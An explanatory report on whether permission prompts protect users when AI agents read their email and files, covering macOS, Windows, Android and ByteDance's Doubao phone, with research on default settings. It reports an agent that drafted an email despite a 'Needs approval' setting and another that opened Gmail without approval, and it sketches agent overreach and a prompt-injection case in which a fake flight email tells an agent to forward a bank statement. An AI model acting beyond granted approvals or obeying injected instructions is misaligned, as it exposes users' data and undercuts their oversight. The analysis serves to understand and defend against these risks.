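# AI agents with default access to email and files: do permission prompts protect users?

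## What is a permission prompt, and what changes when an AI agent is the one asking?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read data and take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are agents that work on a person's own computer. With permission, they can go through files, draft emails and run commands. Users usually give that permission through a permission prompt, a dialog that stops a program until the user allows or denies something. Operating systems have shown these dialogs for ordinary apps for years. The companies that make operating systems and agents must now decide whether agents should need the same approval or be able to read a person's email, messages and files by default.

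A default-on setting is active unless the user turns it off, while an opt-in setting is inactive until the user turns it on. The Mac has both. An outside developer's app needs consent before it accesses the Documents folder, whereas Apple's own assistant, Siri, starts with access. Heer (2026) noted in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that on macOS 27, users have to exclude any app they do not want Siri to reach.

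### How an operating system decides

A program normally runs with all the privileges of the person who starts it. *Why all this privacy protection?*, an article on the macOS blog The Eclectic Light Company, explains that a mail client must be able to read the user's mail, but under the old rules a photo editor could read it too, without the user ever knowing. Apple therefore added a layer between apps and data, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, apps need the user's consent to access files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes.

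The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) uses a small test app, Insent, to trace one such request through the system log. When Insent requests a list of the files in Documents, a sandbox service intercepts the request and queries TCC. TCC first checks for a record that the app has Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that opens nearly all of a user's data to an app, including mail, messages and browsing history. If that record exists, Insent gets the list. If not, TCC checks for a record about this app and this folder. Insent gets the list if that record shows consent, and is denied without a prompt if it shows a refusal. The prompt appears only if TCC finds neither kind of record.

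So an app rarely triggers a prompt. In the logged run, the user took about 2.5 seconds to answer the dialog. On a later run, with consent on record, TCC gave Insent access after about 0.06 seconds without showing a prompt. This kind of consent normally lasts until the user changes it. Apple can also decide for the user. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes how the system now refuses when an app tries to access the private storage of another developer's app, where it used to show a prompt.

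When a person picks a document in the File Open dialog or double-clicks it, macOS treats the choice as permission and shows no prompt. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) calls this "intent", as distinct from consent, and the app Insent has a button for each. A text file the user picks opens at once, but if Insent picks one at random from Documents, macOS shows a prompt. An agent's choice of file is nearly always like the random pick, because people use agents to avoid looking for the file themselves.

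The protection has gaps. It covers only reading, so Insent could still save a new file in Documents after the user had withdrawn consent for it to access that folder. Full Disk Access overrides a refusal for a single folder. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* (2026) found that picking a file or folder through the open dialog can lift the restriction on a protected folder while the settings still show it as in force. A command-line tool has no window for showing a dialog, so macOS applies the permissions of the app that launched it. If a user has given Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's command window, any agent they start from there also has it.

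### Leave to read and leave to act

The Documents prompt grants an access permission, which gives ongoing access to read a kind of data, such as a mailbox or a folder. An action approval allows one particular step, such as sending a message or running a command. People often call both "permissions", but granting either one does not grant the other. For example, someone who lets an assistant read their mail has not agreed to let it send messages in their name.

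Software does not always separate permission to read from permission to act. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that a single switch in macOS 27.2 lets an app "view and send email", along with much else. Apple began to divide that switch in a beta version in November 2026. Full Disk Access has a similar fault. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, objects in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that it has no read-only form, so a user who wants an app to look at files must also trust it not to damage them.

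The two kinds of permission also tend to be enforced by different parties. macOS enforces the folder rule from outside the app, but the dialog for approving an agent's individual steps usually comes from the agent's own maker, and the user has to trust the maker to show it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that their behaviour varied. The Claude chatbot offered a choice of "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Settings like these are standing rules, which are decisions made in advance that cover later requests of the same kind. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner took this for automated review, in which a model, rather than the user, judges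 whether each of an agent's actions may go ahead. ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where it operates a remote browser, it opened Gmail without letting the user approve or deny the action. These products change quickly, and some of this behaviour may already be different.

### One errand, counted

Suppose a user types: "Find my flight confirmation and forward it to my sister." A plausible run looks like this.

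1. The agent searches the mailbox for messages from airlines.
2. It opens one, which turns out to concern last year's trip.
3. It opens another, which is the right one.
4. It reads the ticket, a PDF that the user had saved in Downloads.
5. It looks up the sister's address in the contacts.
6. It sends the message.

That makes five reads across three kinds of data (mail, files, and contacts) and one action that affects the outside world. The number of prompts depends on the arrangement. "Ask once" here means that the system prompts the user the first time it encounters each kind of data or action and remembers the answer.

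| Arrangement | Prompts the first time | Prompts for the same errand a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 6 (5 to read, 1 to send) | 6 |
| Ask once | 4 (3 to read, 1 to send) | 0 |
| Default-on | 0 | 0 |

A messier mailbox, with ten candidate messages to open, would raise the top row to fourteen and leave the other rows unchanged. By the second month, "ask once" and default-on look the same to the user, although the user made a decision only under "ask once".

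A system could let an agent read by default and still ask before it sends each message. The user would see one prompt per errand, when the recipient and the text are there to check. That would catch a message to the wrong sister, but it wouldn't protect whatever the agent read on the way. Many agents send what they read to their maker's servers for processing, so for a user who wants to keep the mail private from that company, the harm is done before the agent asks to send anything. Of the 21 research proposals for agent permissions that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only one addressed this concern.

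The errand also makes it hard to follow least privilege, the old computer security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The task requires one email, but the agent has to search all of them to find it. On a Mac, reading the stored mail requires Full Disk Access, which also covers Messages, Safari data and system logs, according to Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*. An agent can avoid needing Full Disk Access by linking to the user's account at the mail provider. The mail then never passes through the Mac's protected folders, so TCC doesn't apply.

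### What an agent changes

The developer of a layout program knows in advance why it will open the Documents folder, and for some kinds of data macOS requires the developer to explain the reason in the permission dialog. An agent's developer can hardly write that explanation, because the agent's steps depend on what the user later asks for and how the model carries out the request. Michael and Roesner make the more general point that agents do not behave identically from run to run and that there is no fixed limit to what they might do. A user who answers an agent's access prompt therefore has to predict how the agent will use that access.

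An agent also reads text written by strangers, and a language model has no dependable way to tell the user's instructions from the material it is working on. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Anyone who knows an email address can put text into that mailbox. For example, a fake flight confirmation could contain a line in tiny type telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. An agent searching for airline messages will find it. The user's permission to read the mailbox covers the fake too, so it offers no further protection. Requiring approval before sending might still keep the bank statement from going out, if the user checks the address and the attachment. Companies do screen for such attacks. When Michael and Roesner told ChatGPT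 to send a harmless email that imitated an injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. But Michael and Roesner also cite research in which attackers defeat safeguards of this type by adapting their wording.

Each macOS prompt covers one app's access to one source, such as a folder or the contacts, and may look harmless on its own. An agent is useful because it combines these sources. It could learn from the mail when a family is flying, from the contacts where they live, and from a calendar that nobody else will be at home. No single prompt describes that combination. Apple has long recognised a simpler version of this problem and requires the user's permission before one app can automate another, so that automation doesn't bypass other protections. The people a user communicates with never see the prompt, although their data is at stake too. In an October 2026 statement that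 Heer reproduces, Apple pointed out that broad access to communication apps can compromise those people's privacy.

Things can go wrong even without an attacker. An agent overreaches when it takes actions or reads data beyond what the user's request called for. The agent asked to forward a confirmation might also check the user in for the flight, or attach a passport scan because airlines often want one. It might open a long exchange with a doctor because the word "flight" appears in it. An approval could catch the first two because they are actions, but opening the doctor's messages is only reading, which the user has already given the agent access to do.

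### The last check, or a ritual

Supporters of prompts can argue that the user knows things the software does not. Michael and Roesner give the example of a built-in rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, and it would override the wishes of someone who never wants to share the details at all. No general rule suits both people, so the software has to ask. A prompt also fails safely, because nothing happens if the user is away or unsure. An agent's steps are not fixed in advance, and it may be acting on a stranger's instructions. A prompt before it sends an email may be the only chance for the user to check that the message is what they wanted, and they can't take it back once it is sent.

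Critics respond that this describes an ideal user, and that prompts make real users less careful. Every dialog adds friction, meaning the time, attention and extra steps required before a system grants something. People also respond less to things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Critics most fear approval fatigue, in which someone approves requests without examining them because there are too many. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted more than they should have. Apple concedes part of this in its guidance for organisations that manage their staff's devices, which describes prompts that arrive at inopportune moments and lead to "incorrect choices". On this view, a prompt that nobody reads is worse than none, because it leaves a record of consent and shifts the blame to the user.

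Frustration with permission prompts can even lead users to give an app more access. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) observes that when folder permissions cause trouble, the simplest remedy is usually to give the app Full Disk Access. The same blog warns elsewhere against doing this just to avoid prompts. A user tired of prompts about Documents and Downloads may end up giving the app access to their mail and browsing history too.

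The two arguments apply differently to the two kinds of permission. A folder prompt on macOS appears once, so repetition is a weak objection to it. The bigger problem is that it covers uses nobody can foresee. Action approvals concern a definite step, so they are better suited to being a last check, but an agent that asks before every step produces many of them. Measurement is needed to tell whether people still examine them at that point or approve nearly everything.

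## What can agents read on Windows, macOS and Android before the user is asked?

On a Mac or an Android phone, an agent from an outside company can read almost nothing before the user is asked. Neither system opens the user's mail, messages or contacts to a newly installed app until the user agrees. An assistant from the company that makes the operating system usually starts with more access. On macOS 27, Siri can reach a Mac's apps unless the user excludes them, and in July 2025 Google widened what its assistant Gemini could do with the phone and messaging apps on Android. Microsoft is an exception. Its agent for local files is off until someone turns it on, and it must then request access to the user's folders.

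### Windows: off at first, then six folders at once

Microsoft's agent Copilot Actions can click, type and scroll in apps as a person would, and it can work on files stored on the PC. Microsoft announced this local version in October 2025 for Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. It depends on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default, according to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Copilot Actions reads nothing on the PC unless an administrator turns on that setting, which turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

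Once the setting is on, Windows gives each agent its own account, separate from the user's, and a second Windows session with its own desktop, which runs alongside the user's. Microsoft calls this session an agent workspace. Windows can then apply file rules to the agent much as it would to another person sharing the computer, and can tell the agent's actions apart from the user's. The separation also causes a small bug, in which someone who shuts down the PC while Copilot is busy may see a warning that "Someone else is still using this PC."

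The agent's account can't open anything in the user's personal directory except the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Microsoft changed how the agent gets access to those six folders.

Microsoft introduced the design in a blog post, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). It wrote that during the preview the agent would have access to folders such as Documents and Downloads, and would need the user's authorization only for data elsewhere. In the same post, Microsoft promised that an agent would get only what the user explicitly gave it permission to use. The two statements are consistent only if turning on the setting counts as permission for the folders. The support page was consistent with this reading, since it said that Windows granted read and write access to all six folders when the setting was on, and the only way it offered to prevent this was to turn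 off the whole feature.

The news site Windows Latest drew attention to this in November 2025 and asked Microsoft about it. On December 5, Microsoft revised the support page to say that turning on the feature doesn't by itself let an agent read the user's files, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files*. From preview build 26100.7344 onwards, Windows shows a consent dialog when an agent tries to access files in the six folders. Windows Latest called the revision a clarification, but it looks like more than that, since the new controls exist only in the newer builds. The older sentence about granting access is still on the page, a few lines above the new one.

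The user now has three choices for each agent. "Allow always" lets the agent into the folders whenever it needs them, "Ask every time" brings up a dialog at each request, and "Never allow" refuses without asking. The dialog that Windows Latest saw had a "Not now" button instead of "Never allow", so someone who wanted to refuse for good had to find the agent's page in Settings.

None of the choices lets a user grant access to one folder but not the others. A user who wants an agent to sort holiday photos must also let it into Documents, where the tax returns are, and Downloads, where saved email attachments end up. The access includes writing, so the agent could also change or delete files. The reviewer at Windows Latest wanted to give two of Microsoft's other agents, Researcher and Analyst, permanent access to Documents while making Copilot ask each time, and could not. Permanent read and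 write access to six folders falls well short of Microsoft's own principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

Without folder consent, an agent in the workspace can use any app installed for all users of the PC and open any folder that every signed-in user can open, such as the public user folders. Microsoft suggests that people who want tighter limits install apps for particular users only.

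Most email is stored outside the six folders. The older desktop version of Outlook keeps its synchronised copy of a mailbox in a hidden application folder, but it normally saves archive files in Documents, where an agent with folder access could open them. An agent can reach email more directly through an agent connector, which is software that links it to an app or a system tool. Windows requires the user's permission before an agent runs a connector, and the agent's settings page lists each connector separately, which gives users finer control over connectors than over the folders. In the example that Windows Latest reproduced, the connectors covered File Explorer and the System Settings app.

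All of this applies to agents that run in the workspace. A Windows desktop program has traditionally run with the full rights of the person who starts it, so it could open that person's files without showing a dialog. An outside company's agent installed as an ordinary desktop program would start with more access than Microsoft's own agent has in its workspace.

The last revision listed on Microsoft's support page is from December 2025, when the feature was still in preview. Microsoft wrote then that it would add more granular controls before general release. It had already backed down once over a similar default, when it made Recall, which takes regular screenshots, opt-in before launch.

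### macOS: one rule for Siri, another for everyone else

Apple has enforced consent for file access since macOS 10.15, released in 2019. A newly installed third-party agent can't read the user's mail, messages, Documents folder or Desktop until the user grants access. It may be able to read files in places that Apple doesn't protect. For example, most apps downloaded from the web can read a "Projects" folder that the user made directly in their home folder.

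Mac users are less able than before to avoid Apple's AI altogether. In *macOS 27 Golden Gate*, the developer Tsai (2026) quotes a review by Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who called generative AI "unavoidable" on the new system. Earlier versions had a switch that turned off Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and deleted its models from the disk.

Apple's recent changes concern other companies' agents. On October 2, 2026, the company published a notice to developers about Full Disk Access. Apple said that this permission exists so that backup apps can work, and that it largely sidesteps the controls that protect private data. According to Apple, some developers were using it in ways that exposed everything on a user's Mac without the user's full understanding, and the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Apple said it would add controls so that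 people could grant this access only through "very explicit user action".

Heer read the notice as a response to a dispute over whether Meta's agent Muse had read a journalist's private messages without permission. He also objected to how Apple described Full Disk Access, which is not only for backup apps. He had given it to disk utilities, a design program and Terminal to avoid a stream of requests. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, covered the notice the day it appeared and also pointed out that the permission has other uses. Neither could say how strict the new controls would be. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, noted that Apple had given no details and no date.

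Details of Apple's changes to two permissions came on November 16 with the second test version of macOS 27.3. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) presented them as changes for apps that use AI agents in particular, but the rules apply to other apps too.

Apple split Device Control and Data Access, the broad switch that lets an app operate other apps, into two permissions. "Accessibility" is now for assistive technology, such as software that lets a disabled person control the Mac by voice. "System & App Protection Override" is for automation tools, which include most agents that work by clicking through other apps. A user can limit this override to particular apps. Hackett quotes Chance Miller of 9to5Mac, who gives the example of a tool that is allowed to use Mail but not Messages. This limit does narrow an agent's access, but an agent allowed to operate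 Mail can still search the mailbox and send email.

The other is Full Disk Access itself. Before 27.3, an app that had tried to open a protected folder usually appeared in the settings list already, and the user only had to flip a switch beside its name. Tsai describes what replaced this in the second beta:

1. The user opens System Settings, clicks a plus button and finds the app on the disk. The app no longer appears in the list by itself, and dragging its icon into the list no longer works.
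2. A dialog appears in which the default button is "Choose Folders". This grants access to selected folders only.
3. A user who wants to grant everything must click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
4. The dialog then lists each type of data the app could reach, and the user has to click a red "OK" button beside every one.
5. Only after that can the user click "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter a password and confirm the change.

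From then on, a red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings.

It would be hard to complete all these steps without thinking, and people who stop partway will tend to end up with the narrower option. But users only have to complete them once. The agent can then read everything for as long as the permission lasts, with no further dialogs about the disk. Apple has also added an option to make apps ask each time they need access, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). An indicator appears in the menu bar whenever one app controls another through the new override.

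The indicator annoyed early testers more than anything else in the update. Several complained on Reddit that they couldn't dismiss it. One wanted to hide it for apps they had already approved, such as utilities that arrange windows on the screen. A general rule is difficult because these utilities need the same override as an AI agent and may use it all day, so their users would see the warning constantly.

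Apple left two large exemptions. The first is for disk backup and assistive apps, whose makers can apply for an entitlement (a special authorisation from Apple) to keep the older, simpler process for new installations. Known apps of these kinds keep it for now without applying. The second is for permissions that users granted before the update, all of which stay in force. A person who gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer of 2026 will see none of the new dialogs for it. If someone gave that access to Terminal, each agent they start from there will apparently continue to get it too. The update does not restrict apps that already have access, although MacDailyNews' *Apple introduces new system-level privacy guardrails in macOS 27.3* (2026) presented it as a way to stop outside apps from quietly harvesting data.

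### Choosing folders, and counting the emails in them

In the second beta, users had to choose which folders to allow. An app couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had allowed, so its developer could only show instructions and hope that people followed them. Tsai considered this more work than before. Apple advised users who didn't know which folders to pick to contact the developer. Kevin Grant, another developer whom Tsai quotes, doubted that apps would cope with every combination of allowed and refused folders, or that users would understand what they were choosing. Grant thought an app should work out what it needs and request that in plain terms.

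The third beta went some way towards this. It added Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, as Pandey (2026) reported on December 4 in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The dialog also shows how many emails or messages the app could reach if the user agrees, according to Levytam (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) described this count on December 5 as a warning about how much mail a person could be exposing to AI services.

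This partly fixes a problem with the older prompts. A request for "access to Mail" is abstract, while "41,000 emails" (an invented figure) gives the user some idea of how much they are handing over. But the user still can't tell from the number which messages the agent will read, whether it will send them to a company's servers, or what they contain. A doctor's 41,000 emails may be very different from another person's. The user also still has to allow access to the whole mailbox or none of it, so they can see that the request is excessive but can't narrow it.

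Users generally liked the redesign more than developers did. The commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, had feared that Apple would make the restrictions too tight, but concluded that users were getting more control over their Macs. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, was also relieved. Another commentator, Max Weinbach, thought the changes arguably made macOS friendlier to agents, which is plausible because someone who would never share a whole disk might well agree to share one folder. Tsai, a developer, worried partly that the underlying permissions system is unreliable. Finer choices are less useful if macOS doesn't always record them properly, and his customers still report apps that never appear in the permissions list after the user has added them. Fixing this can require an undocumented command or, in the worst cases, reinstalling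 macOS.

As of December 7, 2026, these changes had not reached the general public. Apple gave developers a release candidate of macOS 27.3 that day and will release it to everyone if no further bugs turn up, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). Until then, people who don't install test versions are on macOS 27.2.1, whose release Levytam (2026) reported on November 9 in *Apple Releases macOS Golden Gate 27.2.1*. They still have the single broad switch and the simpler route to Full Disk Access.

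Apple also restricts what apps can do with data after reading it. According to dig.watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*, the App Review Guidelines, which set the conditions for selling through Apple's App Store, now require developers to disclose that they share personal data with an outside company's AI and to get permission first. This rule covers uploads to a company's servers, which a folder prompt does not. But Apple enforces the guidelines by reviewing apps, and many Mac programs, including agents, come straight from their makers' websites and never go through that review.

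### Android: what Google changed in July 2025

Android keeps each app's data in private storage that other apps can't open, so an outside agent can't read Gmail or WhatsApp messages by opening those apps' files, and no ordinary permission prompt would let it. For data Android holds centrally, such as contacts, text messages, the call log and the calendar, an app must show a permission dialog, and the answer normally stands until the user changes it. Users can allow access "only this time" to the camera, microphone and location, but not to contacts or texts. If nobody opens an app for some months, Android withdraws its permissions.

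Two special permissions let an app bypass the isolation between apps. Notification access lets it read incoming messages as they appear in notifications. An accessibility service can read what is on the screen and tap buttons, which is much of what an agent needs. The user has to turn each one on in the settings, after a warning. So an outside agent on Android also starts with access to almost nothing, but turning on one of these permissions can let it see into nearly every app.

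In June 2025, Google told Android users by email that from July 7, Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". When Gemini Apps Activity is on, Google saves a person's conversations with Gemini and can use them to improve its products, and human reviewers read some of them. Before then, people who turned the setting off could not make calls or send messages through Gemini.

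Google presented the change as good for privacy. In one respect it was, because people could now ask Gemini to call a relative without agreeing to a lasting record, although Google would still keep the conversation for up to 72 hours. But some users had turned off the activity setting to keep Gemini out of their messaging apps. The change gave Gemini access they believed they had blocked, and Google's email about it didn't clearly explain how to undo it. Users could still disconnect each app in Gemini's settings.

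The change had more to do with acting than reading, since it let Gemini place calls, send messages and set timers. At the time, Google's help pages said that Gemini could not read or summarise WhatsApp messages through the connection. Much of the alarm in the summer of 2025 was about Gemini reading everyone's chats, which went further than what Google had announced. The fair complaint was that Google had let Gemini act in other companies' apps by default and left users to opt out.

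Google later chose the opposite default for reading personal data. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and searches when it answers. The feature was off by default at launch, and users choose which of these sources to connect. Once a user connects a source, Gemini can consult it without asking again.

### The Doubao phone: access built in at the factory

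ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, went further in December 2025. With the phone maker ZTE, it released a test version of an assistant, named after its chatbot Doubao, on a phone called the Nubia M153. The assistant could look at the screen and operate other companies' apps. For example, a user could ask it to compare a product's price across several shops, and it would open each shop's app and search.

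It could do this because it held the Android permission INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software create taps and key presses inside any app. Android reserves this permission for software that the phone's manufacturer has approved as part of the system, so an app from a store can't get it, and no dialog lets a user grant it. ByteDance said the assistant operated the phone only with the user's authorisation and handed control back for sensitive steps such as payments. Those safeguards were built into the assistant, and Android itself did not stop it from operating other apps.

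The makers of those apps objected within days. Users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging them out or preventing them from signing in, and on December 3 ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking special measures and suggested that the phone had triggered its existing security checks. Users had similar problems with Alipay, Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and several banking apps. On December 5, ByteDance said it would restrict the assistant's use in financial apps, in some games, and for collecting the rewards that apps offer to active users.

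The app makers had both security and commercial reasons to resist. Software that taps buttons at high speed looks like fraud, and a bank that can't tell the two apart has good grounds for blocking both. A shopping app also earns money from what people see while they browse, and loses that income when an assistant browses for them. Whatever their motives, the permission system had no way for the companies to refuse access, but they did so anyway. The phone's owner may have consented, but the other WeChat users whose messages were on that screen had not.

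### Directions of travel

Apple has added friction, while the other companies have moved in both directions. Google removed some in July 2025 but launched Personal Intelligence as opt-in. Microsoft's first design opened six folders with one setting, and the company added a consent dialog within two months. ByteDance removed friction with the Doubao phone but gave up some of its access almost at once. When companies opened access by default, complaints from the press or other companies often led them to restore some limits.

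A more consistent difference is between a platform's own assistant and its competitors. The version of macOS that makes outside agents go through a series of red buttons also expands Siri. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reports that in the 27.3 updates Siri can do more within and across Apple's apps and carry out actions created by outside developers. Heer doubts that Apple is restricting Full Disk Access to protect Siri, but he points out that the effect on competitors is the same whatever the motive. Even an outside agent that he trusted and wanted to use would struggle to compete with an assistant that never has to ask for permission. He worries that platform owners could use privacy arguments to keep rivals out.

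Apple can answer that Mac users already trust it with everything on their computers, so letting Siri read their mail adds no new company that could misuse it. Heer accepts that this makes sense up to a point. The argument is weaker against prompt injection and overreach, which can happen whoever makes the agent. If those risks justify the new dialogs, they apply to Siri as well.

The table shows what agents can read on each system before the user is asked. The Windows entries describe the December 2025 preview, and the macOS 27.3 entries describe the November and December 2026 test versions.

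| System and agent | On at the start | Needs one consent | Needs consent each time | How to revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, Copilot Actions | Nothing. Once an administrator turns the feature on: public folders, and apps installed for all users | All six personal folders together, under "Allow always"; connectors | The six folders, under "Ask every time" | The agent's page in Settings, or turn the feature off |
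| macOS 27, Siri | Apps the user has not excluded | Nothing further for those apps | Nothing further for those apps | Exclude each app in the settings |
| macOS 27.2, outside agents | Files outside the protected locations | Each protected folder; Full Disk Access; control of other apps, as a single switch | Nothing | Privacy & Security settings |
| macOS 27.3, outside agents | The same; earlier grants also stay in force | Chosen private folders; control of chosen apps; Full Disk Access, after several confirmations | Access that the user has set to "ask each time" | Privacy & Security settings |
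| Android, Gemini | Calls, messages, WhatsApp and utilities, mainly for taking actions (July 2025) | Gmail, Photos and other Google data, through Personal Intelligence (January 2026) | Nothing for sources already connected | Disconnect each app in Gemini's settings |
| Android, outside agents | Their own files | Contacts, texts, call log and calendar; notifications; the screen | Camera, microphone and location, under "only this time" | App permissions in Settings; Android also withdraws them from unused apps |
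| Doubao phone (December 2025) | System-level ability to operate other apps | The user's authorisation, given to the assistant | Payments and similar steps, which the user completes | Through the assistant; app makers can also block it |

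## How much does the default setting decide what people share?

Users can change nearly every setting in that table, so the default matters only if many people leave it alone. Researchers usually test this by offering two groups the same choice with a different option already selected. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 such comparisons with 73,675 participants. In yes-or-no choices, people took an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was already selected than when they had to select it. Across all the comparisons, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'.

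We can't assume the 27-point figure holds for mailboxes, because the results varied so much. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Defaults influenced decisions about products and services more, and environmental decisions less. Jachimowicz and colleagues did not analyse privacy choices separately.

### Why people leave settings alone

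Changing a setting takes effort, and many people never open the settings. Some also take a default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it had a good reason. A default can also feel like something people already have, so switching away from it feels like a loss.

Jachimowicz and colleagues compared these explanations by having two trained coders rate how strongly each experiment's design would trigger each one. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. In real systems, that difficulty varies a great deal. Chile, for instance, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

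People can also keep a default because they don't know there is a choice. Experiments tend to miss this because participants normally see the question. A Mac user who has never looked at Siri's settings has not been asked to choose, so more people may keep a default inside an operating system than one on a form.

Two findings suggest that defaults sometimes have less influence. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults lost influence when people distrusted whoever had set them, which could weaken defaults set by companies with a poor record on privacy. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which a default had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. But people setting up a new computer usually want to finish the questions quickly, so the default may still influence them.

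### Cookie notices and tracking prompts

The large experiment most relevant to data access tested consent for cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Over four months, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different consent notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Some notices had a tick box for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing, or for each outside company. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on desktops accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did, and between 1% and 4% ticked at least one.

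Those percentages include the many visitors who ignored the notice. The gap is wider among people who accepted everything or refused everything on the notices with a box for each purpose. Utz and colleagues compared their figures for this group with three million records from Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices to websites.

| Share who accepted everything | Boxes empty at the start | Boxes ticked at the start |
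|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 sites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The Cookiebot figures are observational. Site owners chose their own designs, so the sites with ticked boxes may have differed in other ways. Still, the figures show the same pattern on a far larger scale.

The 0.16% figure probably understates how many visitors were willing to accept tracking. When other visitors saw equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more accepted than declined. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who don't much mind cookies won't make the effort to switch them on. The two-button result is also an imperfect measure of preference. In a small follow-up survey, 16 of the 61 people who had clicked a notice said they thought the site wouldn't work otherwise, and 44 said the notice annoyed them. The experiment therefore shows that design changes people's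 choices, but it doesn't establish what they would choose after thinking about it.

The stakes were also low. Most visitors to the site normally left within ten seconds, and those who submitted a choice typically took four to eight seconds. People may take more care over their email than over a shop they don't expect to visit again.

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. Before then, tracking was on unless the user found the setting that limited it, and most people left it on. The analytics company Flurry estimated that in the first weeks after the change, about 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, later reported that nearly half of the people who saw the prompt agreed. The two companies studied different apps and counted users differently,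 so the true rate is uncertain, but even the higher estimate is well below the rate under the old default.

Apple's prompt has no preselected answer and forces people to choose, as the two buttons on the German site did. In both cases, a substantial number of people may agree. Far fewer agree when the question is an empty box they can ignore. So "asking first" can have quite different results, depending on whether the question appears on the screen or stays in a menu.

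### Windows Recall, from default-on to opt-in

Microsoft's Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets users search them. It can record any email or message that appears on the screen, in any app. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new class of computers called Copilot+ PCs and planned to turn it on by default.

Security researchers soon found that Recall's database was unencrypted and that any app on the machine could extract it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that the screenshots included credit card and social security numbers. In June 2024 Microsoft made the feature opt-in, as Warren reported in *Windows won’t take screenshots of everything you do after all*. It then withdrew Recall from the launch. A timeline by the blogger Voss dates the redesigned test version to November 2024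 and the general release to April 2025. The released version was opt-in, encrypted the screenshots and required the user to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN.

Microsoft's encryption reduced the risk to each person who used Recall, and its new default meant fewer people faced that risk without choosing it. In 2026, the researcher who had broken the original version extracted Recall data again. The BL:UF reports that he needed only an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that the feature was working as designed. Either way, the default still protected people who had never turned on Recall, because they had no screenshots to extract.

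Making Recall opt-in did not protect the people its users talked to. If one person turned it on, it could keep a copy of a friend's messages, including those set to disappear. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal changed its Windows app to block screenshots by default. Recall gave app developers no simple way to exclude their own windows, so Signal used a Windows feature meant to stop people copying films. The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own blocks that July. Signal's users could turn its block off, so a friend who wanted privacy still had to rely on the person with the PC to leave it on.

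Recall is still available and opt-in. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, each person who uses a PC must opt in separately, Recall saves nothing unless they do, and users can remove it. Its reach is also limited, since The BL:UF reported in September 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it.

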